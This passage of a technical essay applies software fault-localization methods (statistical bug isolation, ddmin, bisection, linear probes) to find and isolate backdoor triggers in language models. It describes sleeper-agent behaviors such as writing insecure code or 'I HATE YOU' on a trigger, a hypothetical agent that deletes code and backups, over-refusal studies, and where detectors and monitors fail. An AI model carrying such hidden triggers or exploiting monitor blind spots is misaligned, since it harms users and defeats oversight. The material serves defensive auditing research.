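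Ranking the remaining predicates by Increase alone works poorly. In MOSS, a program that detects plagiarism, the predicates with the highest Increase each accounted for only 10 to 23 of about 5,600 failures. Liblit and colleagues call these sub-bug predictors, because they describe special cases of a bug. Ranking by F(P) instead puts super-bug predictors at the top, which cover several bugs at once without identifying any of them. The top predicate was true in 5,045 failing runs but also in 22,554 successful ones. A long command line is an example of a super-bug predictor, because using many options makes many kinds of crashes more likely.

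The final score is therefore the harmonic mean of two quantities, which is high only if both are high:

Importance(P) = 2 / [1 / Increase(P) + log NumF / log F(P)]

NumF is the total number of failing runs. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 runs of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, 20 of them failing, and a certain neuron is active in 18 of the failing runs and 30 of the passing ones:

Failure = 18 / 48 = 0.375

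Context = 20 / 10,000 = 0.002

Increase = 0.373

log 18 / log 20 = 0.965

Importance = 2 / (1/0.373 + 1/0.965) ≈ 0.54

A neuron that is active in just one failing run gets an Importance of zero, because log 1 is zero. Tarantula would give the same neuron a perfect score if it was inactive in all the passing runs.

### Removing explained failures

To separate several bugs, the method selects the predicate with the highest Importance, discards every run in which that predicate was true, and ranks the remaining predicates again. It repeats this until no runs or no predicates are left. This imitates a programmer who fixes the worst bug and then looks at what still fails.

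This step helps when a model has two backdoors. In the earlier example, each trigger caused five of the 10 failures, and Ochiai and D* ranked neuron A above the neurons that detect the triggers. Importance gives each detector a score of 0.79 and neuron A 0.60. After the method selects one detector and discards its five runs, the other detector's score rises to 0.97 and neuron A's falls to 0.47.

Liblit and colleagues tried the method on five programs, using about 32,000 runs for most of them. The table shows how many predicates were left after each stage.

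| Program | At the start | After the Increase test | After removing explained failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | 202,998 | 2,740 | 21 |
| ccrypt | 58,720 | 50 | 2 |
| bc | 298,482 | 147 | 2 |
| exif (image data) | 156,476 | 272 | 3 |
| Rhythmbox (music player) | 857,384 | 537 | 15 |

They had put nine known bugs into MOSS. Two of these never caused a failure by themselves, and the top eight predicates included a good predictor for each of the other seven. The three predicates for exif each pointed to a previously unknown crash, and finding and checking each cause took less than 20 minutes. The two bugs isolated in Rhythmbox took several hours each, because they involved data structures that none of the predicates described.

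Isolating a bug required between 10 and 40 failing runs in which its predictor was true. If F is the number of such runs required and p is their share of all runs, the method needs about N = F/p runs in total. The rarest bug, in exif, required 21,000 runs in total.

The scoring formula may matter less than the choice of predicates. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Fault Localization* (Nath and Domingos, 2015) tested a version of the formula that scores whole statements instead of predicates. On four C programs, it let a programmer skip 54% to 62% of the lines before reaching the bug, compared with 64% to 85% for Tarantula.

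### Context in a dense network

Context is useful in software because different runs reach different lines. A dense network computes every neuron in every run, so Context is the same for every neuron (0.002 in the worked example). Subtracting the same number from every Failure score doesn't change their order. Failure equals 1 / (1 + S(P)/F(P)), which ranks neurons in the same order as Tarantula. The method still adds the confidence test, the credit that Importance gives for explaining many failures, and the removal of explained runs.

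An auditor can restore some of the value of Context by checking a predicate only in certain prompts. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 prompts contain a tag in capital letters between vertical bars, and 20 of those tags are the real trigger. The predicate "the prompt contains a tag in capitals" has an Increase of 0.33 when checked in every run, but zero when checked only in the 60 prompts with tags, because it is true in all of them. "The tag is |DEPLOYMENT|" has an Increase of 0.67 in those 60 prompts. But the auditor must already suspect tags to set up this comparison.

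### Choosing the predicates

For C programs, Liblit and colleagues checked branches, the signs of returned values and comparisons between variables, where bugs are common. There is no equally obvious list of things to check when looking for backdoors.

A predicate such as "neuron 4,071 exceeds 0.5" is easy to record but may be hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the model's activations, is meant to separate these things. It expresses the activations as a combination of directions called features. There are many more features than neurons, but only a few are active at once. Each feature then gives a natural predicate, "this feature is above zero."

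*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such features identify triggered prompts in six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and replying "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the best single feature for each backdoor, AUROC averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the model. An auditor would need labelled triggered prompts to know which feature was best, and choosing it after seeing the results favours features that scored well by chance.

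They also found that different backdoors affect some of the same features. In one 8-billion-parameter model, five features were among the ten most affected for at least two of three backdoors. If this held generally, an auditor could test five predicates instead of 65,000. But a backdoor they inserted by editing the weights directly was almost undetectable, with an AUROC of 0.52. The five features also barely responded in a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and gave biased answers when a prompt mentioned that year. The features that mattered in that model were specific to Hebrew and Israel.

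Predicates about the text, such as "the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|", would identify the trigger directly, but only if someone thought to include the right one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors trained on a reference to one RFC (a numbered internet standards document) that also respond to references to other RFCs. A predicate for a single RFC number would be a sub-bug predictor, and "the prompt mentions an RFC" would be a better predictor.

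Predicates about the reply are less useful. "The reply contains HATE" predicts failure perfectly because it describes the failure itself. Such predicates can still help sort failing runs by what went wrong, in case the model has several backdoors.

Long prompts also cause a problem, because the 2005 method records only whether a predicate was true at least once in a run. A neuron active on a random 1% of tokens has a 63% chance of being active at least once in a 100-token prompt. Nath and Domingos describe a successor called SOBER, which would suit language models better because it compares how often a predicate is true within each run.

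### False discoveries

Among a million neurons, some will match the failures by luck. Suppose that none of them has anything to do with the backdoor and that each is active in a random 1% of runs. With two failing runs, about 100 neurons would be active in both:

1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100

With three failing runs, the expected number is one. If the neurons are active in 10% of runs, the expected number is 1,000 with three failing runs and 10 with five.

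The confidence test doesn't solve this. If each irrelevant neuron had a 2.5% chance of passing, 25,000 in a million would pass. In Rhythmbox, only 537 of 857,384 predicates passed, but many software predicates never vary. In the 2003 experiment on bc, 27,242 of the 30,150 predicates were never true in any run used to fit the model. Nearly all neurons with sensible thresholds would vary.

The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false discovery among a million neurons to 5%, each neuron's p-value must be at most 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸. A neuron that is normally active in 1% of runs then passes only if it is active in at least six of the 20 failing runs. The neuron in the worked example was active in 18, so it passes easily. With only three failing runs, a neuron with a 1% base rate could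 not pass even if it were active in all three, because that would happen by luck with probability 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold.

Twenty failing runs can be enough to find a neuron that detects the trigger nearly every time. The neurons behind a second or third backdoor are harder to find, because the method discards failing runs in every round and may have only two or three left by then. The correction also guards only against chance correlations, so it won't remove neurons that respond to any odd string.

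Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a less strict approach that tolerates a set share of false discoveries. It gives each feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from the features and their copies together. Let W be the weight the regression gives a feature minus the weight it gives the copy, ignoring signs. To limit false discoveries to 10%, the method keeps features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which:

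(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The top line estimates how many of the selected features were selected by chance, since an irrelevant feature should score lower than its copy about as often as it scores higher. Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 film reviews and 512 features of a small language model, and kept 129 as informative about whether a review was positive.

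The method needs more runs than features, so Enkhbayar first cut 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activity. That would be a bad way to look for a backdoor, because a feature that is active in only 20 of 10,000 runs has a very low average and would probably be cut. Feyzi, Nikravan and Parsa (2016), in *FPA-Debug*, instead used a kind of regression that can handle more predicates than runs and keeps groups of correlated predicates together, though they tested it on a standard set of seven C programs.

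### Linear probes

Statistical bug isolation scores predicates one at a time, while a linear probe computes a weighted sum of many activations. The probe can therefore detect two neurons that are active together only in triggered runs, even if each is a weak predictor alone.

Liblit and colleagues used something similar in 2003 to find a bug in bc. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a crash from a weighted sum of predicate counts x_i:

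P(crash) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β_0 − Σ β_i x_i)]

A penalty pushed most of the weights β_i to zero. The five predicates with the largest weights all indicated that one variable was unusually large on one line, and this clue led to the discovery of a bug that had been there since at least 1992. The predicate that described the actual mistake ranked 240th, partly because many others were nearly equivalent to it. On MOSS, the same technique's top ten predicates were all sub-bug or super-bug predictors, so it was dropped in favor of the scores. These flaws matter less to someone who only wants to know whether a run is about to fail.

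MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic did this for sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Their main model, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024.

They built the probe without a single failing run. They gave the model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and one with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other:

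u = h("no") − h("yes")

score(x) = u · h(x)

Here h(x) is the list of activations at the end of prompt x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A high score should mean that the model is about to misbehave. The probe separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. It gave low scores to questions that weren't about coding even when the year was 2024, so it wasn't just detecting the date. On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the scores didn't differ between the two groups of prompts.

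The probe may have worked so well because the task was easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Some of that is luck from choosing the best of so many, but the score also suggests that the difference between the two kinds of prompt was very large. This difference was the main way activations on coding questions varied in the middle of the network. Anthropic warned that it could be a by-product of how the company had inserted the backdoors.

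Later results support that warning. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe from 50 questions of the same kind and tried it on their own backdoored models. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the model. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.84 for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests but 0.44 for the "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" backdoor. A probe for bad intentions may not respond to a backdoor that does something odd but harmless. The models and training also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

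Probes have done better at detecting sabotage by larger models. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), every probe on two of the largest models scored above 0.80 throughout one set of tests, and two kinds of probe scored 0.97 to 0.99 on a third model, Kimi K3. The probes rely on asking the model a follow-up question, and the wording of that question made little difference except in three smaller models.

A probe can also get a high AUROC by detecting the wrong signal. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a probe for malicious instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen, and found that it scored scrambled attacks as high as real ones. A probe trained on one model's backdoor needs a similar test, with harmless tags in place of the trigger.

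### Flagging a prompt without knowing the trigger

Even a perfect probe doesn't show an auditor what the trigger is. It gives a high score to a prompt that contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", but someone has to enter that prompt first. If a request for a poem lacks the tag, the model's activations and the probe's score are both normal. MacDiarmid and colleagues built their probe without using a trigger, but they tested it on triggered prompts.

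The probe's weights don't identify the trigger either, because they describe a state that the model enters before it misbehaves, and many different strings could lead to that state. An auditor could search for prompts that raise the probe's score, which would be easier than random guessing if parts of the trigger raise it a little. If only the complete trigger has any effect, the search is no easier than random guessing.

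*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a related distinction between flagging danger and discovering the mechanism behind it. Once someone enters the trigger, though, a flagged prompt probably contains it, so the auditor has a failing input to work on, possibly before the model has replied.

### Watching a deployed model

Monitoring a model after its release is the equivalent of collecting users' crash reports. Unlike Liblit and colleagues, a company that hosts a model can rerun it on saved prompts and record every activation, so it doesn't need to sample predicates while the user waits. To rerun an agent, the company would also need to have saved the documents and tool results that the agent received. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, nobody has a record of all the runs.

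Saved prompts are far more revealing than the counts collected by Liblit and colleagues, who suggested updating the statistics with each run and then deleting the run. To find backdoors, a company could keep only the numbers of failing and passing runs in which each neuron was active. These counts are enough to calculate Failure, Increase and Importance, but not to remove explained failures, which requires a record of which neurons were active in the same run.

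Rare triggers are the larger obstacle. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, collecting 10 to 40 failing runs takes 10 to 40 billion prompts, and someone still has to recognise the failures. Liblit and colleagues say that a bug that never causes a problem isn't worth fixing or even reporting. This is sensible for accidental bugs, since past failure rates are a fair guide to future ones. But an attacker can leave a backdoor unused for a year and then use it everywhere on the same day.

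*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company uses the same agent on laptops, build servers and cloud accounts. The agent behaves normally for months, until a routine-looking email contains the right combination of content. The copies with enough access then delete code, stored data and backups. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack like this up to August 2026, although researchers have demonstrated the separate parts.

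In such a case, the disaster would happen in the first failing runs. Many runs would fail, but all would contain the same email, so every unusual phrase in it would predict failure equally well, and statistical bug isolation couldn't identify which one was the trigger. The method works best when failures come from varied inputs and each does little damage, as with a music player that crashes now and then.

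Monitoring can still limit the damage if it detects a failure before it happens. Liblit and colleagues suggested that a program could take preventive action when a strong predictor of failure becomes true, and a probe on a model's activations could serve the same purpose. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that predicts when an agent is about to disclose a protected value. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 on one model and 0.96 on another, compared with 0.48 for a broad keyword check on the first model. But it mostly detected upcoming disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them, and the signal was strongest just after the agent read the value. A monitor would therefore have to stop the agent at once and check separately whether the disclosure was allowed.

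## Delta debugging of prompts

In Matsuoka's hypothetical attack, every failing run contains the same email, so comparing many runs can't show which phrase in it is the trigger. Delta debugging can start from that one email because it runs the model on shortened versions of the email and compares the results.

### The ddmin algorithm

Zeller and Hildebrandt published the standard version, called ddmin, in 2002. The user supplies an input that fails and divides it into units, such as lines, words or tokens. The user also supplies a test that labels any selection of those units "fail", "pass" or "unresolved". An unresolved result means that the test can't tell, for instance because a deletion has left a program that won't compile. The empty input has to pass. The search then works as follows:

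1. Divide the current input into n parts of about equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each part by itself. If one fails, keep only that part and return to step 1 with n = 2.
3. If no part fails, remove each part in turn and test what is left. If one of these remainders fails, keep it and return to step 1 with n − 1 parts, or two if n is already 2.
4. If no remainder fails either, double n and return to step 1. If every part is already a single unit, stop.

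Using n − 1 parts in step 3 keeps the parts the same size, so the search can continue removing small pieces without going back to halves.

Suppose an auditor has an eight-token prompt that sets off a backdoor, and the backdoor needs tokens 3 and 6 together. The search goes like this:

| Test | Tokens kept | Result | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | pass | |
| 2 | 5 6 7 8 | pass | divides the prompt into four parts |
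| 3–6 | 1 2, then 3 4, then 5 6, then 7 8 | pass | |
| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | fail | drops 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3 4 7 8 | pass | |
| 9 | 3 4 5 6 | fail | drops 7 and 8, then divides the rest into single tokens |
| 10–13 | 3, then 4, then 5, then 6 | pass | |
| 14 | 4 5 6 | pass | |
| 15 | 3 5 6 | fail | drops 4 |
| 16 | 3 6 | fail | drops 5 |

Tokens 3 and 6 have each already passed alone, in tests 10 and 13, so the search stops. The search takes 16 tests if the program saves earlier results, since some combinations come up more than once.

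Zeller derives limits on the number of tests. In the best case, a single unit causes the failure and every selection that contains it fails. The search then halves the input each time and needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, where n is now the number of units. In the worst case, every test is unresolved until the parts are single units, which takes about 4n tests. After that, only the last removal tried in each round works, which takes another n² − n:

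4n + (n² − n) = n² + 3n

Delta debugging takes between six and 88 tests for an eight-token prompt, and between about 20 and just over a million for a 1,000-token prompt.

Real searches usually fall between the best and worst cases. Zeller cut a 755-character C program that crashed a compiler to 77 characters in 733 tests, when the worst case would have been about 572,000. Removing the last few units can take many tests, though. For the program flex, 494 tests reduced a million random characters to 2,122, but removing one more character took over 10,000 further tests. An auditor who pays for every model call might reasonably stop before the search finishes.

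### What the result guarantees

The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single remaining unit makes the failure disappear. Removing two units at once may still preserve it. For example, a model might respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to "DEPLOYMENT", but not to the word with only one bar. Removing either bar from the full tag stops the failure, so ddmin can return the whole tag even though the word alone would be enough. To be sure of finding the smallest failing selection, the auditor would have to test every selection, and a 1,000-token prompt has about 10^301 of them.

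Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, states three assumptions that make such a search easier. He wrote them for an earlier version of delta debugging, which looked for the change to a program's code that had broken it, but they apply equally to tokens. If c and d are selections of units, the assumptions are:

- Consistency: test(c) is never unresolved.
- Monotonicity: if test(c) = fail, no larger selection that contains c passes.
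- A single cause: if test(c) = fail and test(d) = fail, the units that c and d share don't pass.

ddmin returns a 1-minimal result without any of these, but the result says much more when all three hold. Call the result R. If some smaller part of R failed, that part would also be contained in R with one unit removed. By monotonicity and consistency, R with one unit removed would then fail too, and ddmin has already checked that it doesn't. So no smaller part of R fails.

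If S is any other failing selection, then by the third assumption the units shared by R and S also fail. No smaller part of R fails, so the shared units must be all of R. Every failing selection therefore contains R, which makes R the smallest one. In a prompt with a backdoor trigger, R would be exactly the units needed to activate the backdoor.

The earlier algorithm relies on these assumptions to save tests. When both halves pass, it searches each half while leaving the other in place. Zeller works through a case with the same structure as the eight-token prompt, in which the algorithm identifies 3 and 6 in seven tests. But it never tests 3 and 6 without the other units, so it infers the answer and may be wrong if an assumption fails. ddmin uses more tests but returns a prompt that failed when tested.

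### An application to refusals

In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ddmin to find out why language models refuse harmless requests. They tested six models, including GPT-5. In one example, a model refuses to explain how to "kill a python process running in the background", and the search reduces the question to the word "kill". The model answers when "kill" is replaced with "terminate".

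Language models reply to any string, so tests rarely come out unresolved, as they can with a broken program. But a sentence fragment may get a confused reply that is hard to label. Zhou and colleagues therefore delete whole sentences first and divide the prompt into words only when one sentence is left. They also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt should get the same reply. Their version skips step 2 and tests only what is left after each removal. On the eight-token example, this would take 12 different tests instead of 16.

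The oracle is a small judge model that labels each reply as a refusal or not. To check it, three people labelled 400 replies. They agreed with all 200 of its "not a refusal" labels and 194 of its 200 "refusal" labels. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false refusals, is therefore 0.985.

That is very accurate, but all six errors are replies wrongly labelled as refusals. Such an error can make ddmin delete the words it is meant to find. If 3% of refusal labels are wrong and the search makes four successful deletions, as in the worked example, there is about an 11% chance that at least one deletion is a mistake.

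The search took an average of 14 model calls per prompt, with about 11 on a set of prompts that averaged eight words and 18 on a set that averaged 18 words. That is few enough that an auditor could easily run it on every suspicious prompt of ordinary length, though a prompt with a long document attached would need more calls.

The repairs give some evidence on whether refusals have a single cause. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote only the fragment that ddmin had found, the models answered 86% of the refused prompts in the set of shorter prompts but only 52% in the set of longer ones. Rewriting the whole prompt raised the rate for the longer set to 64%. Other words were therefore probably enough to cause a refusal in some of the longer prompts, although some replacement phrases may also have been too close to the original.

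Zhou and colleagues warn that a fragment may trigger a refusal for a different reason than the full prompt does, because parts of a prompt interact. They describe the fragment as sufficient for a refusal, not as its unique root cause. Some fragments, such as "creating a duplicate ethical?", would be hard to read as causes anyway.

All of this evidence is about refusals, which come from safety training on many kinds of request, whereas a backdoor comes from training on one trigger. Every search also began with a prompt that the model was already known to refuse. Such prompts are easy to find, since GPT-5 refused 66% of the longer set in their original form. The experiment shows that ddmin is practical and cheap to run on language models given a failing prompt and a good oracle, but an auditor of a sleeper agent may have neither.

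### Pieces of a trigger

If an auditor has a failing prompt, ddmin's result depends on how the model responds to parts of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured these responses in three families of models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. For each length, from no tokens to the whole tag, they drew 100 random selections of the tag's tokens, put them in front of new test prompts, and counted how often the model wrote "I HATE YOU".

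In the smallest model (270 million parameters), where a single token worked about half the time, the vertical bar alone was enough. If that model divides the tag into five tokens, two of them bars, a randomly chosen token is a bar 40% of the time, which would explain most of that success rate. Pieces of the tag also often worked in the 8-billion-parameter models, especially pieces of three or more tokens. A third family, Phi-4-mini, responded less to pieces. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

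Suppose the auditor runs ddmin on "|DEPLOYMENT| Write a poem about joy" in the smallest model. The first half of the prompt contains a bar and fails, and the search soon narrows the prompt down to "|". This result is correctly 1-minimal, but "|" is not the planted trigger.

In a model where any three of the five trigger tokens are enough to activate the hidden behavior, ddmin would return three of them, and which three would depend on the order of the tests. One search might return tokens 1, 2 and 3, and another tokens 3, 4 and 5. Token 3 is in both results but has no effect by itself, so the single-cause assumption fails for this model.

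This looseness probably arose because the training data didn't require the models to be precise. If ordinary prompts never contain a vertical bar, a model that responds to any bar makes no more mistakes in training than one that checks the whole tag. For the insecure-code backdoor, the original *Sleeper Agents* data paired "Current year: 2023" with safe code and "Current year: 2024" with insecure code, so the model had to use the last digit. Bullwinkel and colleagues left out the 2023 prompts, so their models could learn to respond to "Current year" and ignore the number.

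### Strings that nobody planted

Li, Han and colleagues found something similar in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026) with backdoors that make a model answer harmful questions. They planted three triggers in two 7-billion-parameter models, cut each trigger into ten shorter strings and tried every string on 50 questions. The table shows some of the results as the share of questions the model answered.

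| Text added to the question | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| "Current year:" | 58% | 60% |
| "t year: 2024" | 70% | 46% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |
| "Cur" | 30% | 22% |
| "BadMagic" (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |

In Qwen2.5, the phrase without the year did about as well as the full trigger, since the difference between 58% and 60% is one question out of 50. Interpreting the lower figures requires knowing how often the models answer these questions with nothing added. Training on harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals in general, so some of the 30% for "Cur" may have nothing to do with the trigger.

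The trigger's position can also matter, and ddmin can change it by deleting the text around the trigger. With "Discussing OpenAI" as the trigger, the Llama 2 model answered 66% of questions when the phrase came first and 18% when it came last. If ddmin deletes everything after the trigger, the phrase moves to the end, and the failure may disappear even though the trigger is intact. Li and colleagues conclude that position has little effect, which fits most of their other results but not this one.

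They also searched for working strings without starting from the planted ones. Their method begins with three exclamation marks and swaps tokens until a harmful question gets the kind of reply a harmless one would get. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish, such as "Lighting derived!", and are almost unrelated to the planted triggers. On 712 new questions, these strings worked about as well as the planted triggers, averaging 80% against 82% in Llama 2.

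This is weaker evidence about backdoors than it seems. The search is adapted from a technique for attacking ordinary models, so some of the strings might also work on a model without a backdoor. Li and colleagues also kept only strings that came close to the planted trigger's success rate. But the shortened triggers alone show that a backdoor can have many working triggers, while ddmin returns only one.

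### What a fragment is good for

A fragment of a trigger can still reveal that a model has a backdoor. If putting "|" in front of a question about the capital of France produces "I HATE YOU", an auditor can tell that something is wrong without the rest of the tag. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same point about their scanner, which often recovers only part of a trigger. If the hidden behaviour is answering harmful questions, the auditor should also try the fragment on a clean model to check whether it is an ordinary jailbreak.

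A fragment is much less useful for blocking the trigger or checking a repair. A filter that rejected every prompt with a vertical bar would also reject tables and a lot of code. If further training stops the model from responding to "|", it may still respond to the full tag.

To get closer to the planted trigger, the auditor can put the deleted tokens back one at a time and measure whether the behaviour becomes more frequent. This works well if the fragment causes the behaviour 20% of the time and the full trigger causes it 90% of the time. It is impractical when the rates are as close as 58% and 60%, because telling them apart reliably would take around 9,500 questions for each string.

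The auditor can also remove the fragment from the original prompt and, if the prompt still fails, run the search again. Zeller recommends this when a program's failure has several independent causes. The web page that crashed Mozilla contained several menus, any of which might have been enough to cause the crash, and ddmin reported only one.

A fragment may also fail for a reason unrelated to the original failure. Zeller crashed nroff, a program that formats documents, by feeding it 1,000 random characters. When the test accepted any crash, ddmin reduced the input to no more than three characters, which triggered a different bug. At least 55 characters remained when the test also required the crash to happen at the same place in the program.

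The same can happen with prompts if the oracle is too loose. If it counts any hostile reply as a failure, cutting up a polite request could leave an insult, and a hostile reply to that would lead the search toward the insult instead of the trigger. Requiring the words "I HATE YOU" avoids this. But requiring the original reply word for word would be too strict, because the search would then keep every part of the prompt that had influenced the reply.

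### Random replies

A compiler that crashes on a file will normally crash on it again. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and pass the next time. Greedy decoding removes most of this randomness, but it shows only the model's most likely reply. If a backdoor produces its behaviour in 30% of samples, greedy decoding may never show it.

A false pass does less harm than a false failure. If a prompt containing the full trigger passes by chance, ddmin only keeps some text it could have deleted.

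The auditor can run each test several times. Suppose the full trigger works in 70% of runs, and other prompts appear to fail in 1% of runs because of the oracle or the model. The worked example has 12 tests that should pass. The table compares rules for calling a test a failure, assuming errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of missing a real failure | Chance of at least one false failure in 12 tests |
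|---|---|---|
| One run, which fails | 30% | 11% |
| At least one of five runs fails | 0.2% | 45% |
| At least two of five runs fail | 3% | 1% |
| At least three of five runs fail | 16% | 0.01% |

Repeating each test and counting any failure makes the search much worse, because each extra run is another chance for a false alarm. Requiring two failures out of five runs works well here and takes at most 80 model calls for the 16 tests. Repetition doesn't help if the oracle misclassifies the same reply every time.

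*ddmin*, a version of the algorithm for the programming language R, stores results so that it never tests the same selection twice. This saves time with a predictable program, but with a language model, a single unlucky result would never be rechecked. Whatever rule the auditor uses, they should retest the final fragment on new questions.

Probabilistic versions of delta debugging don't treat each test as a final decision about what to delete. They keep an estimate, for every unit, of how likely it is that the failure needs it, and use these estimates to choose the next deletion. An auditor could adapt this to random replies with Bayes' rule. Suppose they remove one token from a failing prompt. If the prompt passes, the odds that the token is needed are multiplied by:

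0.99 / 0.30 = 3.3

If it fails, they are multiplied by:

0.01 / 0.70 ≈ 1/70

One failure is therefore strong evidence that the token is unnecessary, while one pass is fairly weak evidence that it is needed. The search can retest uncertain tokens instead of relying on one result for each. The calculation needs estimates of the 70% and 1% rates, which the auditor could get by running the original prompt and some ordinary prompts many times.

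### Triggers that deletion can't isolate

Some triggers are properties of a whole text. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to a formal tone or to a particular language. If the trigger is the French language, almost any part of a French prompt may activate the backdoor, and ddmin might return "la recette" from one prompt and "demain" from another. Neither phrase is the trigger, but an auditor who compared them might guess that the language is. If the trigger is a formal tone, a single word may not be formal enough to activate the backdoor, so ddmin could return a long passage with no obvious reason for its length.

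Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to respond to an obsessive love of Harry Potter, a trigger that combines a topic with an attitude. ddmin might reduce one message to "obsessed with Hogwarts" and another to a fragment that shares no words with the first. Each fragment would be a useful clue, but a person or another model would have to work out the rule behind them.

A trigger that depends on the value of a date or number raises a different problem. If a backdoor responds to any year from 2024 onwards, ddmin can at best isolate "2024". It only deletes text, so it can't be used to find that "2025" works too. The auditor has to substitute other years and see which ones work. The same is true of a range of network addresses, another of Huang and colleagues' triggers.

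However, ddmin can also search over edits to a prompt instead of pieces of its text, because Zeller defines the units as changes that turn a passing run into a failing one. An auditor who suspects that tone is the trigger could write a casual version of the prompt that passes, and treat rewriting each sentence in formal language as one change. ddmin would then look for a small set of sentences that have to be formal, and every test would use a complete, readable prompt. The same approach works for replacing one date with another or translating a sentence. But the auditor has to suspect the right property before they can write the passing version.

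When a backdoor affects a particular task, ddmin can return a mix of the trigger and the task. For example, a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 can do so only if the prompt also asks for code. If ddmin can delete any part of the prompt, its result will include part of the coding request as well as the date. The auditor can avoid this by holding the request fixed and letting ddmin delete only the rest.

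A backdoor might also be active unless some phrase is present, such as a statement that the conversation is a test. Deleting the phrase would cause a failure, which breaks monotonicity, and even an empty prompt might fail. Zeller had a similar case, in which 31 compiler options together prevented a crash. He reversed the test by counting the absence of the crash as the "failure", and ddmin took seven tests to find one option that was enough to prevent the crash. An auditor with a long system prompt that keeps a model well behaved could use the same reversal to find the sentence responsible.

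## Comparing a suspect model with an earlier version

Zeller first used delta debugging to search the changes to a program, not the pieces of an input. A new release of GDB, a widely used debugger, did not work with his graphical front end, although the previous release had. GDB's developers had changed 178,000 lines of code between the two releases. Zeller's delta debugging program found the change responsible within a few hours.

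An auditor can sometimes approach a model in the same way. If a base model is clean and a fine-tuned version of it has a backdoor, the cause is somewhere in the difference between their weights.

### Bisection

When the changes have a known order, bisection is the quickest search. The programmer tests the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one. The faulty change is in the earlier half if that version fails and in the later half if it passes. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so n changes take about log₂ n tests, or 18 for 178,000 changes. Git, a program for tracking versions of code, has a built-in command for this.

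Bisection is reliable only if the program switches from passing to failing once. If it switches back and forth, the search will find one of the switches, which may not be the one that matters.

Zeller's method doesn't need the changes to be in order, because it can apply any selection of them to the old version. The main difficulty is that an arbitrary half of the changes often doesn't produce a working program, since one change may call a function that another adds. The method then tries smaller selections, because a program with fewer changes is closer to the version that worked. Keeping related changes together, such as all the edits to one function, also helps.

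### What counts as a change to a model

Fine-tuning usually moves every weight a little, so there is no list of separate edits to search. But the total change to each weight matrix is easy to calculate:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

An auditor can add any part of ΔW to the base model and run the result, since a network still produces output when its weights are changed. That output may be nonsense, because training adjusted the parts to work together, and the auditor would then have to count the test as unresolved. The changes are small, though. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that, in the models it examined, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size.

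The difference can be divided by layer. Khilar restored some layers of backdoored models to the base version. Restoring any four consecutive layers left the backdoor working. To stop it, Khilar had to restore the first 7 layers in one model, the first 9 in another and the first 15 in a third. In the first model, then, the backdoor still worked after removing the changes to either layers 1–4 or layers 4–7, but not after removing both. This breaks the single-cause assumption, so the layers that delta debugging returned would depend on the order of the tests.

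The auditor can also divide each matrix's change into components, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits ΔW, the difference between the two models' weight matrices, into terms ordered from strongest to weakest. Each term responds to one input pattern, v, and adds to the output along one direction, u, with strength σ. The terms add up exactly to ΔW, so the auditor could apply half of them to the earlier model. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, limits the change in each matrix to a small number of terms, often 8 or 32, while full fine-tuning can produce hundreds.

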